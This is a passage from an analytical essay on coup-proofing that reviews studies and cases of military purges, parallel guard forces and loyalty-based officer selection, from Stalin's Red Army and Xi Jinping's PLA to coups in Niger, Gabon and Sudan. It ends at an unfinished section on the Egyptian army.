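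In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's leading theorist of mobile war, and seven other commanders, who were shot within hours. By the end of 1938 Stalin had removed three of his five marshals and most of the generals who commanded armies, corps and divisions. The army discharged about 35,000 officers in those two years, but not all of them died or went to prison, and it had taken back about a third by 1940. Konstantin Rokossovsky came out of prison that year and went on to command an army at Moscow and a front at Stalingrad.

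Historians once thought that Stalin had removed between a quarter and a half of the officer corps. Later estimates, which cover the whole corps and subtract officers who were reinstated, put the lasting loss at less than a tenth in each of 1937 and 1938. Roger Reese, a historian of the Red Army, argues that the army's growth did more harm than the purge. The army expanded from about 1.5 million men in 1937 to about 5 million in 1941, and it would have been severely short of trained officers even if Stalin had arrested nobody.

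Reese's argument is convincing about lieutenants and captains but less so about the most senior officers, whose losses were far heavier and whose replacements might have commanded only a regiment a year or two before. Reese also leaves out the effect of fear on the survivors. The Red Army could still fight skilfully under a good commander, as Georgy Zhukov showed in August 1939, soon after the worst of the purge, when he crushed a Japanese force in Mongolia with a well-coordinated tank attack. But Wuthnow notes that Hitler saw the collapse of Soviet military leadership as an opportunity when he decided to invade.

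Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), carried out a smaller purge in early 1978. He accused a group of officers and civilians of plotting against him, had thirteen people executed and dismissed some 250 officers. That May, rebels based in Angola captured the mining town of Kolwezi, and French and Belgian paratroopers had to intervene. The purge may not explain the defeat, because the army had done just as badly against the same rebels in 1977, when Moroccan troops came to its rescue. By then Mobutu had been favouring loyalists for years.

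Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, finds that coup-proofing prevents coups, but that autocrats who face a high risk of a coup and rely heavily on structural measures against it are more likely to face an insurgency. He uses Zaire to illustrate this pattern. The finding is about how rulers organise their forces, so it bears only indirectly on purges.

### China: corruption or disloyalty?

Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has purged the PLA twice. According to Wuthnow, the first campaign, up to 2015, caught mostly lower-ranking generals in regional and logistics jobs, possibly because Xi was not yet powerful enough to target more senior ones. The second began in July 2023 with the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles, and has reached the top of the PLA.

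Lin and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, count 36 Chinese generals and lieutenant generals officially purged between 2022 and February 2026. Another 65 had been absent from meetings they should have attended. Of the 47 officers who held the rank of full general in 2022 or reached it afterwards, 41 had been purged or were missing. The count of missing officers is less certain than the count of confirmed purges, because a general can disappear for an investigation and come back, as one theatre commander did before Xi replaced him.

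In January 2026 the purge reached Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. Zhang's father had been a close friend of Xi's father, and analysts had long regarded Zhang as Xi's closest military ally. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that in August the state removed both men from the Central Military Commission, the seven-seat body that runs the armed forces. Only Xi and one general remained on the commission. The party expelled both men in September, and its October plenum confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures in all.

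The official reasons have become more political. When the defence ministry announced the fall of nine senior officers in October 2025, it cited crimes involving very large sums of money. By January the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, was accusing Zhang and Liu of political as well as corruption problems and of trampling on Xi's authority as the commission's chairman. *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the September announcement alleged disloyalty outright.

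Thomas Christensen, a China scholar at Columbia University, argues in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* that the corruption charge cannot explain why Xi singled out Zhang, because anyone near the top of the PLA has paid, taken or tolerated bribes. He thinks Xi saw Zhang either as a direct threat or as disloyal for failing to meet his goals, and that the two are hard to separate. Taylor Fravel of MIT gives more weight to performance, because a purge this deep suggests to him that Xi was unhappy with how the PLA's leaders were doing their jobs.

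Wuthnow tests the competing motives against the careers of 43 officers who fell between 2023 and 2025. If Xi were destroying a faction, most of them should have known one another, but only 18 had ever worked with or near He Weidong and ten with Miao Hua. Few had notable links to Zhang. Of the 15 who fell before June 2024, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the department that buys equipment. Xi gave a speech that month on rooting out corruption, and of the next 25 to fall, 21 came from elsewhere and 16 were operational commanders. Wuthnow concludes that Xi was mainly trying to get the PLA ready for war by 2027, his own target. In 2025 discipline inspectors had orders to look for unrealistic combat exercises.

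This is good evidence against a simple factional struggle. It is weaker evidence against the theory, which Wuthnow attributes to Guoguang Wu, that Xi follows a "Stalin logic" of constant upheaval. Purging generals who don't know one another would suit a ruler who wants every general to feel unsafe. Wuthnow replies that Xi, unlike Stalin, has left most senior officers in place. That is true of Wuthnow's 43 names, but much less true of the full generals if the missing ones have been removed.

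Corruption probably explains the start of the campaign, when the evidence pointed to missile procurement. Loyalty is the most likely motive for removing Zhang, as Wuthnow also allows. For most of the others, the public evidence doesn't show whether the motive was corruption or loyalty, and Xi may not separate the two himself. Personal ties have offered little protection. By February 2026, investigators appeared to have looked into 32 of the 35 officers Xi had promoted to full general since 2020.

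### How much has the purge weakened the PLA?

The clearest signs of damage come from the large exercises around Taiwan. Lin and colleagues found that in 2024 the PLA launched two of them, each within three or four days of the event that provoked it. In 2025 it took 19 days in April and 12 in December. The April exercise was also smaller, and the PLA did not announce its name until the second day. The Eastern Theatre Command had no commander from March to December that year. Seven days after Xi appointed one, the PLA held the larger and better-planned December exercise. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to 6.

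Four exercises are a small sample, and Beijing may have had political reasons to wait. Routine activity also increased in 2025, with record numbers of ships and aircraft around Taiwan. But the pattern is what one would expect if acting commanders can keep patrols running but struggle with operations that several services must plan together.

Analysts disagree more about how long the damage will last. Fravel calculates that the purge has affected about 52 percent of the PLA's 176 most senior positions. Xi has to fill the highest theatre and service posts from the grade below, which has lost 56 officers out of 145 positions. Officers usually serve three to five years in a grade before promotion, so Xi must either leave posts empty for years or promote people early. Bonny Lin thinks a large campaign against Taiwan would be incredibly difficult in the near term, though Christensen points out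 that a blockade would still be relatively easy.

In his contribution to the CSIS collection, Wuthnow expects the new generals to be better educated and more technically skilled, and notes that the PLA came out stronger from its 2015–16 reorganisation. He is more doubtful in his longer essay, because the PLA is still investigating itself and nobody outside it except Xi can check the results. In The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, says that removing corrupt officers strengthens the army. But the purge also removed Zhang, who fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam and was the most senior officer with combat experience.

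Xi has begun to fill vacant senior posts. By August 2026 new full generals had taken over key commands, although CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that many other senior posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders. In November observers identified new theatre commanders from their insignia and seats at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). James Char, a Singapore-based scholar of the Chinese military, expects the Central Military Commission to stay short of members until the party congress in late 2027.

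Zhang Shengmin is the only general left on the commission beside Xi. He made his career in discipline and personnel work and joined the Politburo, the party's top governing body, in October 2026, ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Xi has removed leaders of the political department, the military courts and the legal commission, which were also supposed to watch the army. Wuthnow warns that the discipline inspectors, now the only watchdog Xi has not purged, could become a vested interest themselves.

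## Do parallel armed forces prevent coups?

Discipline inspectors can report a plot, but a ruler needs a parallel armed force to stop a tank column on its way to the palace. The evidence suggests that such forces help rulers defeat coups, but it is much less clear that they discourage officers from attempting them. Some rulers have also lost power to their own guards.

### What a parallel force must be able to do

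Quinlivan distinguishes bodyguards, who stop assassins, from a parallel force, which has to fight soldiers. A parallel force must be able to engage, and perhaps defeat, any disloyal units close to the centres of power, but it doesn't need to match the whole army or win a civil war. It needs the same kinds of weapons as the army, because officers planning a coup will not worry much about lightly armed men. A party militia such as Iraq's Popular Army is too lightly armed. The force also needs bases near the capital and a chain of command that reaches the ruler without passing through the defence ministry. Its members must believe they can take on regular units, or they may stand aside when fighting starts.

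Saudi Arabia's National Guard meets these conditions well. In 1998–99 it was almost as large as the regular army, with three mechanised and five infantry brigades compared with the army's three armoured, five mechanised and one airborne. Its garrisons at Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il stand between the capital and the army's bases near the borders. Another garrison, at Hufuf, protects the oil installations of the Eastern Province, where many of the kingdom's Shiites live.

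A separate chain of command also gives power to whoever runs the force. Prince Abdullah took over the Saudi National Guard in the early 1960s, kept it until after he became king, and passed it to his son Mutaib. In November 2017 King Salman dismissed Mutaib, and the authorities detained him, while Salman's son Mohammed was gaining control of the armed services. The Guard had protected the royal family from the army for decades, but it had also become the power base of one branch of the family.

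### Fewer attempts or fewer successes?

The chance that a ruler falls to a coup in a given year is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. A parallel force can make success less likely but attempts more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that officers attempt six coups per century and 50% succeed, so three rulers fall. A new guard cuts the success rate to 25% but angers the officers, who now attempt ten. An average of 2.5 rulers then fall per century, which is a small improvement, but there is much more fighting. If the officers attempt more than twelve coups, more rulers fall than before the guard was created.

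The most detailed data come from the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports to record who supervised, staffed and equipped the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with other forces. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

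De Bruin also examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to see how parallel forces defeat them. Plotters may struggle to coordinate, because officers from separate forces rarely meet without arousing suspicion. Members of a guard may also expect the new rulers to disband or demote them, which gives them a reason to fight. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her 2020 book, reports that she found the second mechanism much more prominent. Her data fit poorly with Quinlivan's argument that a parallel force makes skilled officers cautious. If that happened often, attempts should become rarer, and they do not.

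Other researchers disagree about both effects. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, reviews the evidence and calls it mixed. For example, the results of Powell's 2012 study of coups differ depending on how he measures counterbalancing. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, find that coup attempts become less likely as rival forces approach an even balance, but more likely again once there are more than about two equally strong organisations. The Saudi army and National Guard were close to being two equal forces, counted in brigades.

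| Study | What it measured | Attempts | Success once an attempt begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell's 2012 study | Paramilitary personnel relative to the regular army | Fewer | Less likely |
| Powell's 2012 study | Number of effective military organisations | No effect | No effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Number and balance of rival forces, 1975–1999 | Fewest at about two equal forces | No robust link |
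| De Bruin | Security forces that counterbalance the army, 110 countries | No fewer, and more just after a ruler creates a new force | Less likely |

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Most earlier studies counted forces from *The Military Balance*, an annual survey whose country experts do not all use the same definitions, and some also counted regular army and marine units. De Bruin collected her own data to avoid this problem, which is a good reason to give her results more weight. In a comment on her book, the economist Jerg Gutmann writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups, and asks how her result on coup success would change with other measures. He, Gassebner and colleagues had tested 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, using more than three million combinations of factors to see which held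 up. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out.

### Who is plotting, and when?

Holger Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became less common there, but a ruler's risk of falling to one during his time in office stayed the same. Both can be true if rulers stay in power longer. If ten successive rulers each govern for four years and five fall to coups, there are five coups in forty years. If each governs for twenty years and five still fall, there are five in two hundred years. Albrecht concludes that coup-proofing ends runs of coups and helps a ruler stay in power longer. The dangerous periods are just after a change of ruler and at the end of a very long reign, when officers start to think about what will follow it.

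A parallel force may also deter some officers and not others. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that, in the same region, counterbalancing and spending a larger share of the budget on defence work better against coups by senior officers than against coups by lower-ranking combat officers. Social spending reduces the risk from combat officers. One plausible reason is that generals can use their authority to bring several units into a plot, and a rival force makes this harder. A captain or major relies instead on popular anger and the few units he can reach. If so, a dataset that mixes the two kinds of coup could show no effect on attempts even though counterbalancing deters generals. But this result covers one region, and De Bruin's sixteen cases suggest that armed resistance is a more important obstacle to coups than the difficulty of coordinating them.

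### When a new guard provokes the army

Officers can see a new parallel force as a rival for money and weapons and as a sign that the ruler intends to weaken them further. De Bruin compares four rulers who created such forces. Soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966, after he built up a presidential guard, and Modibo Keita of Mali in 1968, after he built up a popular militia. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro of Cuba used militarised police and stayed in power. Stevens's police unit had Cuban advisers and modern weapons, and he eventually disarmed the regular army.

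The comparison suggests that police cause less resentment than guards or militias, but her statistics support only part of this. Creating a militia or intelligence service raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while creating a presidential guard or militarised police force has no statistically significant effect. Nkrumah's fate may therefore not be typical of rulers who create a guard.

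Timing may matter as much as type. Sudduth points out that officers may stage a coup to stop a ruler from weakening them, so he needs to act when they are unable to strike. A failed coup gives him that chance, because the plotters are dead, in prison or in hiding, and nobody else wants to be associated with them. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, tests whether dictators use such chances. The study uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in counterbalancing after a failed coup with the change in regimes that had none. Counterbalancing increased moderately after failed coups. Kyzym's examples are Turkey and Sierra Leone, where Stevens survived a coup attempt in 1971.

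### Frightened rulers and misleading statistics

A link between guards and coups may reflect the fears that led rulers to create the guards. De Bruin thinks that new forces provoke coup attempts, but concedes that her data cannot rule out the alternative that rulers in danger are more likely both to create a force and to face a coup. Kyzym's result strengthens this doubt. If rulers create forces after failed coups, and earlier coups are among the best predictors of new ones, some of the attempts that follow a new force would have happened anyway.

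This problem affects her two main findings differently. If frightened rulers build the most guards, countries with guards were at higher risk of coups to begin with, so guards could deter some coups even though those countries see as many attempts as others. The finding that coups fail more often against rulers with guards is harder to attribute to this problem, since one would expect plots against the most threatened rulers to have better support. The bias therefore probably makes guards look less effective than they are.

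But the bias could also run the other way. Hwalmin Jin (2024), in *Coup-Proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement*, notes that scholars have not settled whether rulers coup-proof when the risk of a coup is high or when it is low. A ruler who is already secure can more safely weaken his army, and his guard will then appear to have prevented coups that were already unlikely. Jin also argues that parallel forces are only one part of a ruler's precautions, and combines sixteen indicators, including purges and civilian ministers, into a single score. If a ruler creates a guard and also purges his officers, the guard may appear to prevent coups that the purges prevented.

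### Does protection from coups lead to civil war?

A ruler who spends on guards and neglects the army may be safer in the capital but weaker everywhere else. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) examines 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. It measures the number of effective ground forces, taking their size into account, and counts a civil conflict when fighting between a government and an opponent kills at least 25 people in a year.

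| Effective ground forces | Chance that a new civil conflict begins in a given year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.9% |

If the risk stayed the same every year, a country with one force would have about a 10 percent chance of a new conflict in a decade, and a country with four would have about 46 percent. Each additional force multiplies the odds of a new conflict by about 1.7, but this estimate is uncertain, and anything from just above 1 to almost 3 would fit the data. A coup attempt in the same year multiplies the odds by more than 5.

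A ruler seems to gain little protection against coups from a third or fourth force. In Powell's 2012 study, the number of forces made no difference to coups, and Böhmelt and Pilster find that attempts become more likely again beyond two equal forces. Adding forces may also raise the risk of civil war.

Powell (2017) argues in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that fear of sending a well-trained guard away from the capital keeps a ruler from using it against rebels. The study covers 107 authoritarian countries from 1971 to 2011. For a typical country with three effective forces, the predicted chance of a new conflict is 1.5 percent a year when the ruler faces no threat of a coup, 2.7 percent when the yearly risk of a coup attempt is 10 percent, and 5.8 percent when it is 20 percent. When there is no coup threat, having more forces makes no detectable difference to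 the chance of conflict.

Iraq in 2014 fits this explanation. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki had expanded the country's special operations force from about 4,500 to 10,000 and placed it under his direct control. In June as many as 30,000 regular soldiers reportedly fled from some 800 fighters of the Islamic State. In August, under pressure to resign, Maliki deployed elite troops around Baghdad. In 1986, by contrast, Saddam Hussein had sent most of his Republican Guard to fight Iran.

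The statistical evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the example. Powell measures how many forces a ruler has but not where the ruler sends them. He also estimates coup risk partly from economic growth, and a stagnant economy may itself encourage rebellion. In two of his three main models, the result is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it checks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

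Sudduth's review describes other evidence for this trade-off. In sub-Saharan Africa, rulers who excluded rival ethnic groups from government reduced the risk of a coup but made rebellion by those groups more likely. However, dictators who purged senior officers after a civil war were less likely to see the war resume, perhaps because the purge showed that they were strong.

Hafez al-Asad ended Syria's long run of coups, and no coup removed his family in its 54 years in power. In December 2024, rebels took Damascus after an offensive of less than two weeks, during which much of the army dispersed. Thirteen years of war and the weakness of Syria's allies also contributed, so coup-proofing does not fully explain the defeat.

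An armed guard can also turn a failed coup into a civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but the risk rises when there is a counterweight to resist them. She contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

### The guards of 2023

On 26 July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took power. Tchiani had led the guard since 2011, under Bazoum's predecessor. In March 2021 the guard fought off a coup attempt two days before Bazoum's inauguration, but by 2023 Bazoum was reportedly planning to replace Tchiani. The army could have resisted, but its commanders backed the coup the next day, saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed.

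In August 2023 General Brice Oligui Nguema, who commanded Gabon's Republican Guard, overthrew his cousin, President Ali Bongo, hours after officials declared that Bongo had won another term. No other force opposed the guard. Four years earlier Kelly Ondo Obiang, a lieutenant in the same guard, had tried to seize power. Jin credits the gendarmerie, which normally answers to the interior minister, with helping to stop him.

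Sudan's Rapid Support Forces grew out of militias that fought for the government in Darfur. President Omar al-Bashir used them as a counterweight to the army, and their leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, became rich and powerful. In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the Rapid Support Forces removed Bashir together. He had ruled for almost thirty years, which fits Albrecht's description of rulers who have stayed too long. The two forces staged another coup in 2021, then quarrelled over how quickly the army should absorb Hemedti's men. On 15 April 2023 they went to war with each other, and the fighting has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

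The Russian case is less clear. Wagner was a private military company that the state paid to fight in Ukraine, not a palace guard, and it had no bases near Moscow. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered such groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. The column turned back about 200 kilometres from the city after a negotiated deal. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, so this was arguably not a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, which requires plotters to target the chief executive. Vladimir Putin's real parallel force, the National Guard, did little to stop the column, and the government later moved to give the Guard heavy weapons.

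In Niger, Sudan and Russia, the crisis came when someone tried to replace a force's commander or bring the force under the army's control. De Bruin's data show that creating a parallel force is dangerous, and these cases suggest that dismantling one can be too. But the three cases are a poor guide to how often guards rebel, because loyal guards rarely make the news.

When soldiers mutinied in Niamey in August 2026, Tchiani's old unit, the presidential guard, pushed them back from the palace and, with Russian help, retook the air base, according to sources quoted in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026). The guard had put Tchiani's government in power and could expect little from the next one, the same motive De Bruin found in most of the guards that fought.

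## How much competence does loyalty-based selection cost?

A presidential guard can beat mutineers in the capital even if the rest of the army would fight badly against a foreign enemy. Comparisons of countries at war suggest that regimes lose a lot of fighting power when they choose officers for loyalty, but these comparisons measure competence poorly. Studies that follow individual officers measure it better and suggest a smaller loss. In the British Royal Navy, officers with relatives at the top even fought better than the rest.

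### Comparing countries at war

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing produces worse leaders with less initiative and makes it harder for units to work together. They argue that the difference between the two sides matters, so coup-proofing should do little harm against an enemy that has done just as much of it. They test this on battlefield outcomes from that period. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, cites their work for the claim that counterbalancing makes a state less effective in combat. He argues that parallel forces take resources from the regular army and make coordination harder, problems that would exist even if every commander were excellent.

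Pilster and Böhmelt measure coup-proofing by the number of effective ground forces, which Powell also used in his study of African civil conflicts. To calculate it, one squares each force's share of the troops, adds the squares and divides 1 by the sum. An army of 80,000 and a guard of 20,000 have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5 effective forces. Two equal forces give exactly 2. The result is the same whether the ruler chose the guard's commander for loyalty or for competence. Researchers can therefore use this number to estimate how much dividing an army weakens it, but not the effect of choosing officers for loyalty, unless rulers who divide their armies usually choose officers that way too.

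Battlefield performance is also hard to measure. Scholars often use the loss-exchange ratio, which is enemy casualties divided by one's own. An army that suffers 1,000 casualties and inflicts 4,000 has a ratio of 4, but the reason may be better training, better tanks or control of the air. Statistical controls for equipment help only partly, because a badly trained crew gets less out of the same tank.

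Narang and Talmadge's *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (2018) looks instead at who won. They answered thirteen questions about each army that fought an interstate war over roughly the last century, such as whether an intelligence service watched the officers. According to a summary of the study, Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to lose. Armies with a large role in domestic administration lost at nearly three times the rate of others. Ideological training, paramilitary forces and heavily armed police made no significant difference.

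This is the most direct cross-national evidence on selection, and it suggests that excluding able officers does more harm than keeping a second force. But the estimate is fragile. Every army that excluded officers this way reportedly lost within six months, which probably means there were few such armies. Testing thirteen factors also makes false positives more likely. If none of the factors mattered and they were independent, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test. Several passed, so chance is unlikely to explain all of these results.

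Exclusion may also make soldiers less willing to fight. A contributor to ISSF's *Roundtable 12 11*, a set of reviews about divided armies, points out that racial tension among American troops in Vietnam sometimes led to refusals to fight. An army that bars a minority from command may therefore lose, even with able officers, because soldiers from that minority won't risk their lives for it. The contributor also mentions the Tuskegee Airmen and the Japanese-American 442nd Regiment, which fought very well in the Second World War despite discrimination at home.

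### Frightened regimes are different

The fears that bias statistics on guards and coups also bias these comparisons. The regimes that Talmadge expects to coup-proof most may also fight badly for other reasons, such as poverty or public hostility.

*How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) shows how closely promotions can follow the threats a regime fears. It uses data on more than 10,000 appointments of over 1,200 officers in China's People's Liberation Army. The share of generals on the party's Central Committee with career ties to a top leader rose from 21 to 39 percent around the leadership splits and mass protests of 1987 and 1989 and the downfall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012. The share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 percent when tension with the United States over Taiwan grew from the late 1990s.

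Chinese leaders therefore favoured generals with personal ties to them most when the regime was in trouble at home. A war fought at such a time might go badly whoever commanded, so a simple comparison would overstate the cost of choosing loyal officers. Leaders may also choose only some generals for loyalty. In Mattingly's figures, about six in ten of these generals had no such tie even when the share with ties was at its peak, and he finds that leaders generally try to promote both loyal and professional officers.

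Some studies identify coup-proofed armies by whether the country has had a recent coup, which can be badly misleading. Narang and Talmadge note that neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, so this measure puts their armies in the same category. But American officers accepted civilian control, while Saddam Hussein had purged anyone who might have overthrown him.

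Other errors make the loss of competence look too small. Rulers who have weakened their armies can look for substitutes. Between 1970 and 2001, regimes that had coup-proofed their armies and faced foreign threats tended to seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and to form alliances. If an ally or a chemical attack saves such a regime from defeat, a study that looks only at who won will miss how badly its army fought. The army's weakness still leaves the ruler dependent on the ally or on expensive and dangerous weapons.

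### Weak cadets in Argentina's secret police

An officer's class rank at a military academy is a clearer measure of his ability. For *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel collected the records of 4,287 Argentine army officers who graduated between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit that directed much of the military regime's kidnapping and killing.

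The scores run from 0, for an officer at the top of his class, to 100, for one at the bottom. An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5 percent chance of serving in the battalion if he ranked at the top and a 9 percent chance, 3.6 times as high, if he ranked at the bottom. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at 2 to 4 percent for the first figure and 5 to 14 percent for the second, but they don't overlap.

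The ratio makes the loss of ability sound larger than it was. Applied to a full class, Scharpf and Gläßel's simplest model gives the average battalion member a score of about 61, compared with 50 for the average officer, where higher scores are worse. Underachievers were a clear majority in the battalion, but the model puts about a third of its members in the top half of the class.

The formal models explain why a ruler might want weak subordinates, and Scharpf and Gläßel explain why weak subordinates might want the job. Argentina's army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion. Cadets with poor grades rarely got into the advanced courses that led to higher rank, so they had good reason to volunteer for unpleasant work that more capable officers avoided. Serving in the battalion helped their careers, since its members stayed in the army about 16 months longer than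 comparable officers and retired at higher ranks. The regime also seems to have sorted members by ability, as the weaker ones were more likely to start in the department that carried out the kidnappings. Scharpf and Gläßel cite similar evidence from Nazi Germany, where policemen stuck behind more senior colleagues tried to join the Gestapo, and the leadership gave its better-educated men desk jobs.

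This arrangement may have done the regime little harm. Graduates at the top of their class still had the best chance of becoming generals, so the regular army kept most of its talent. This seems to conflict with Talmadge's use of the same junta as an example of coup-prevention practices. The two accounts are partly compatible, because good grades at the academy don't prove skill in battle, and an army can promote good students but still train them badly. Scharpf and Gläßel suspect, but don't test, that the public suffered more than the regime, because less able agents are worse at telling real opponents from everyone else.

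Mediocre officers can still threaten the ruler, however. Scharpf and Gläßel have since extended their work to 15,000 Argentine officers and added case studies of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and The Gambia, in a book described by the University of Copenhagen (2026). They now argue that fear of a stalled career can lead officers to join a coup as well as to torture for the regime. If so, a mediocre officer is loyal only while the ruler can offer him a better future than the plotters can.

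### When family ties pick better officers

Patronage was also widespread in the eighteenth-century Royal Navy. Horatio Nelson first went to sea at 13 on a ship his uncle commanded. At 19 he passed his lieutenant's examination before a board his uncle chaired, and by 21 he was a post-captain, the rank that gave an officer command of a larger warship.

Voth and Xu (2019), in *Patronage for Productivity*, tested whether men like Nelson were typical. They matched 5,848 officers to 3,904 ships between 1690 and 1849 and used family trees to identify relatives of the men who held the navy's two top posts. They then compared officers promoted to post-captain while a relative held one of these posts with officers promoted in the same year without that connection. The two groups had done equally well before promotion. In the five years afterwards, the connected officers captured or sank more ships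 and fought in more actions. Their lead was 0.126 such events a year, which is large given that the average officer managed 0.177.

Duels between single ships are a particularly good test because they usually began with a chance meeting at sea. British captains won 115 of 172 duels, lost 16 and drew 41. Connected captains were 23 percentage points more likely to win, and differences in the number of guns explained little of this gap. They lost as often as the others but almost never drew, so their advantage may have come from determination as much as seamanship.

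Voth and Xu explain the result with a model in which an admiral knows his relatives better than he knows strangers. This helps him choose better officers if he wants to win battles, but family ties lead to worse choices if he wants to help his family. Suppose that officers' ability averages 50 points, and that half of the variation in their battle records is luck. If a stranger has a record of 80, the admiral's best guess of his ability is halfway between the record and the average, or 65. If his nephew has the same record, and the admiral knows him well enough to rule out luck, he puts the nephew's ability at 80 and promotes him. If both have a record of 20, he puts the stranger at 35 and the nephew at 20, and promotes the stranger. But if promoting a relative is worth an extra 20 points to him, the nephew counts as 40 and is promoted instead.

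The navy's records fit both parts of this argument. Some officers won promotion from an unrelated admiral after a relative in charge had passed them over. They later performed worse than officers whose relatives had promoted them, as one would expect if the relatives knew who was good. Voth and Xu also found, across 49 pairings of the navy's two top men, that connected officers performed best under pairs that promoted on merit and worst under pairs that favoured their families. Promotion also depended more on merit during major wars.

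Better treatment doesn't seem to explain the gap. Connected officers were given ships more often, but they also did better on the same ships, and their advantage lasted after their relative had left office. However, Voth and Xu count relatives up to 16 steps apart in a family tree, and an admiral probably knew little about such distant cousins. Upbringing may be part of the answer. In a later paper, *Legacy on Deck*, Voth and Xu find that the sons of naval officers, including those whose patron had died, captured about a third more enemy ships than other officers did.

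*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) finds the opposite of the navy result among governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Governors with ties to their superior got better-paid colonies, where they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. Supervision probably explains part of the difference. A naval captain who lost his ship faced an automatic court martial regardless of his connections, and his captures were easy to count, while a friend in London could more easily overlook a governor's failures.

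The navy's admirals also had no reason to fear that a good captain would overthrow them, so they could use what they knew about their relatives to find the best fighters. A dictator knows his relatives just as well, but he may use that knowledge to find the most obedient ones instead.

### How large is the loss?

The studies provide evidence that coup-proofing as a whole reduces fighting power, but they give no single figure for the part that comes from choosing officers for loyalty. Narang and Talmadge's threefold difference in defeats is probably too high for that part. Argentina's secret police drew men who ranked on average 11 places lower in a class of 100, and a drop of that size could hardly triple an army's risk of defeat. If the threefold figure is roughly right, most of the damage probably comes from other coup-proofing practices, such as restricted training and divided command,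 or from the regime's other weaknesses.

The loss also depends on how many posts the ruler fills from his community of trust. Suppose he has 100 candidates, including 12 from his community, and can judge their ability correctly. Suppose also that ability is normally distributed, with the same distribution inside and outside the community. The table shows the percentage of officers his average appointee would outperform.

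| Posts to fill | Choosing from all 100 candidates | Choosing only from the 12 in his community |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 98% | 81% |
| 10 | 96% | 61% |

A ruler who fills one post from his own community gives up very little ability. He may give up none if he knows his own people better than strangers, as the British admirals seem to have done, because he is then more likely to pick the true best of the twelve than the true best of the hundred. To fill ten posts, he has to take almost everyone in the community, good or bad. He therefore loses little ability by putting a relative in command of the palace guard, but much more by applying the same rule to every brigade.

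## What changed in the Egyptian army between 1967 and 1973?

Gamal Abdel Nasser came to power in Egypt after young officers staged a coup in 1952. In 1953 he had his closest friend, Abdel Hakim Amer, promoted from major to major general and made commander-in-chief of the army. Amer also chose the officers below him for their personal ties, and in June 1967 Israel routed his army within four days. In October 1973 the Egyptians crossed the Suez Canal against a fortified line and held the far bank against every counterattack of the first week.

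### Loyal to Amer

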